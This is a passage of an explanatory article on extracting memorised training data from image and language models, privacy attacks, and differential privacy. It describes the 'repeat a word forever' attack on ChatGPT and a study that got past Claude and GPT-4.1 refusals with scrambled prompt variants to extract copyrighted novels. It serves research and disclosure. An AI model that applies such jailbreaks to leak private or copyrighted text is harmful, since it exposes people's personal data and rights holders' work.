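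In May, while comments were open, *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) described an attack that needed several orders of magnitude fewer runs of the network. It also extracted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Some newer systems had been trained on data without duplicates but still produced pictures that matched a training image except in some parts. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the earlier attacks on image generators all relied on help such as known captions, access to the training set or large-scale filtering.

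### Making ChatGPT repeat a word

ChatGPT looked much safer than these models because it had learned to answer users instead of continuing stray text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that when ChatGPT was given random snippets, only 0.02% of its output matched known web text, the lowest share of any model tested.

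Then they told it to repeat a word, such as "poem", forever. After several hundred repetitions it often switched to other text, most of it nonsense but some copied from the training data. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers or email addresses. They estimated that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte, but they based that figure on a different model's behaviour.

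OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues counted a passage as memorised only if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with a nine-terabyte collection of web text. With the same automatic check, they found more than 165,000 distinct memorised sequences in a billion tokens of GPT-2 output, far more than the roughly 600 that the 2020 study had confirmed by hand.

The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July and told OpenAI on 30 August, a month before NIST's deadline, then waited 90 days before publishing. Other people had noticed in August that the trick made ChatGPT ramble, but they didn't realise that the chatbot was repeating training data. Anyone answering NIST's question from published research would have missed this attack. In December, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun warning users that such requests might violate its terms. Blocking the request leaves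 the memorised text in the model's parameters, where another prompt may reach it. The trick failed on the other commercial models that Nasr and colleagues tried.

### Why models memorise

Training data is much easier to extract when it is duplicated. Researchers extracted fewer than one in a million of Stable Diffusion's training images, and most of those had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. The study probably overstates the effect of duplication, because it deliberately searched for duplicated images.

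Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't stop a model from memorising text. Nasr and colleagues tested two versions of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Memorised text made up 0.596% of the output from the version trained on deduplicated data and 0.548% of the output from the other. This may be because the developers went over the smaller, deduplicated dataset more times. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that an attacker can extract up to twice as much by combining different prompts, model sizes and stages of training, even after deduplication.

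Larger models also memorise more. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, memorised text made up 0.29% of the output from the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and 0.79% from the 65-billion-parameter version. Models leaked more, too, when they were trained for longer than their size required.

A model may have to memorise some training labels to get close to the best possible accuracy, according to a proof by Feldman that Oprea and Vassilev cite. For example, if only one photograph in the training data shows a certain breed of dog, the model has no general pattern to learn and has to memorise that photograph.

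### Near chance on language models

Extraction recovers the text a model has memorized best, but most training text has a much weaker effect on the model. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tested several attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In most settings, the attacks barely beat guessing. The models had been trained on most documents only about once, among a huge number of others. Membership is also hard to define for text, because a web page outside the training data may share whole sentences with a page inside it.

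Some earlier successes came from flawed tests. Researchers who didn't know what a model had trained on often used old Wikipedia articles as members and articles about recent events as non-members. An attack could then do well just by telling old text from new. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed that simple methods that never query the model, such as looking for dates, beat the published attacks on such tests.

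These results could also mean the attacks were too weak. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that most attacks without LiRA's correction for difficulty can't reliably tell easy non-members from hard members. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the full version of LiRA on language models with up to a billion parameters, in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). Under realistic conditions, it did only a little better than guessing. Given one member and one non-member, it gave the member the higher score less than 70% of the time. Many of its classifications of individual records also changed with chance events during training. LiRA might do better on today's much larger models, but few attackers could afford to run it on them.

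### Whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get books out of four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book, told it to continue exactly as in the original, and kept asking for more. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent variations of the instruction with scrambled words and odd characters until one worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they got these results:

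| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Each row describes a single run with settings tuned to that model, so the table doesn't rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it produced more of the text when the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals.

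They also recovered almost all of *1984* from Claude, although extracting a novel this way costs more than getting it by other means. Most of their experiments yielded 10% of a book or less, even though they had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and every model failed at the first step.

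Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025. Three acknowledged the report. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended in December. Newer models have since replaced all four systems.

These results are compatible with membership inference performing near chance, because copies and quotations of a famous novel are all over the web, while a typical web page may appear in the training data only once.

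### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record, whatever attack they use. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of models that training might produce,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, gives stronger protection. δ is a very small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

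Developers usually get this guarantee by changing the training step. They calculate a separate gradient for each example, shorten any gradient that exceeds a set length, and add random noise to the total before adjusting the parameters.

The formula puts a ceiling on membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring δ, no attack can catch more than 0.27% of the members when ε = 1. The limit rises to about 15% at ε = 5, and at ε = 7 it exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Oprea and Vassilev report that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. The real protection may be much better than these limits suggest, because the formula covers the worst case. Developers can test the protection by attacking their own model, which shows the minimum amount it leaks.

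Duplicates weaken differential privacy's guarantee, just as extra poisoned documents do. If each email counts as a separate record, a phone number that appears in 100 emails has far less protection than one that appears once. Differential privacy also gives no guarantee against property inference.

The main drawback of differential privacy is lower accuracy. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorisation in its tests, but said the model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues concluded in 2023 that existing privacy techniques for diffusion models reduced quality too much for the protection they gave.

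### Who has been harmed?

Most of the text and pictures in these studies were already public, and the diffusion study reported no apparent immediate harm to anyone. But the lack of known victims is only weak evidence of safety. Public data can include things nobody meant to publish, such as the patients' medical photographs in LAION, the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. The danger is greater if a company trains a model on customers' emails or medical records and then lets outsiders query it. An agent that follows an injected instruction can also leak private files, but these come from its prompt or tools, not its training data.

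Copyright holders claim a more definite harm. In December 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft and attached about 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts to get the passages. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. The court held that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and the lyrics memorised inside the model could be infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when Ahmed and colleagues published their paper in January 2026.

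Two US judges ruled in June 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training on books can be fair use. Both noted that the writers who sued hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work. Two months later, Ahmed and colleagues began extracting novels from an Anthropic model. Their results might not have changed either ruling, since a court may give less weight to text obtained with a jailbreak than to text a model produces on request.
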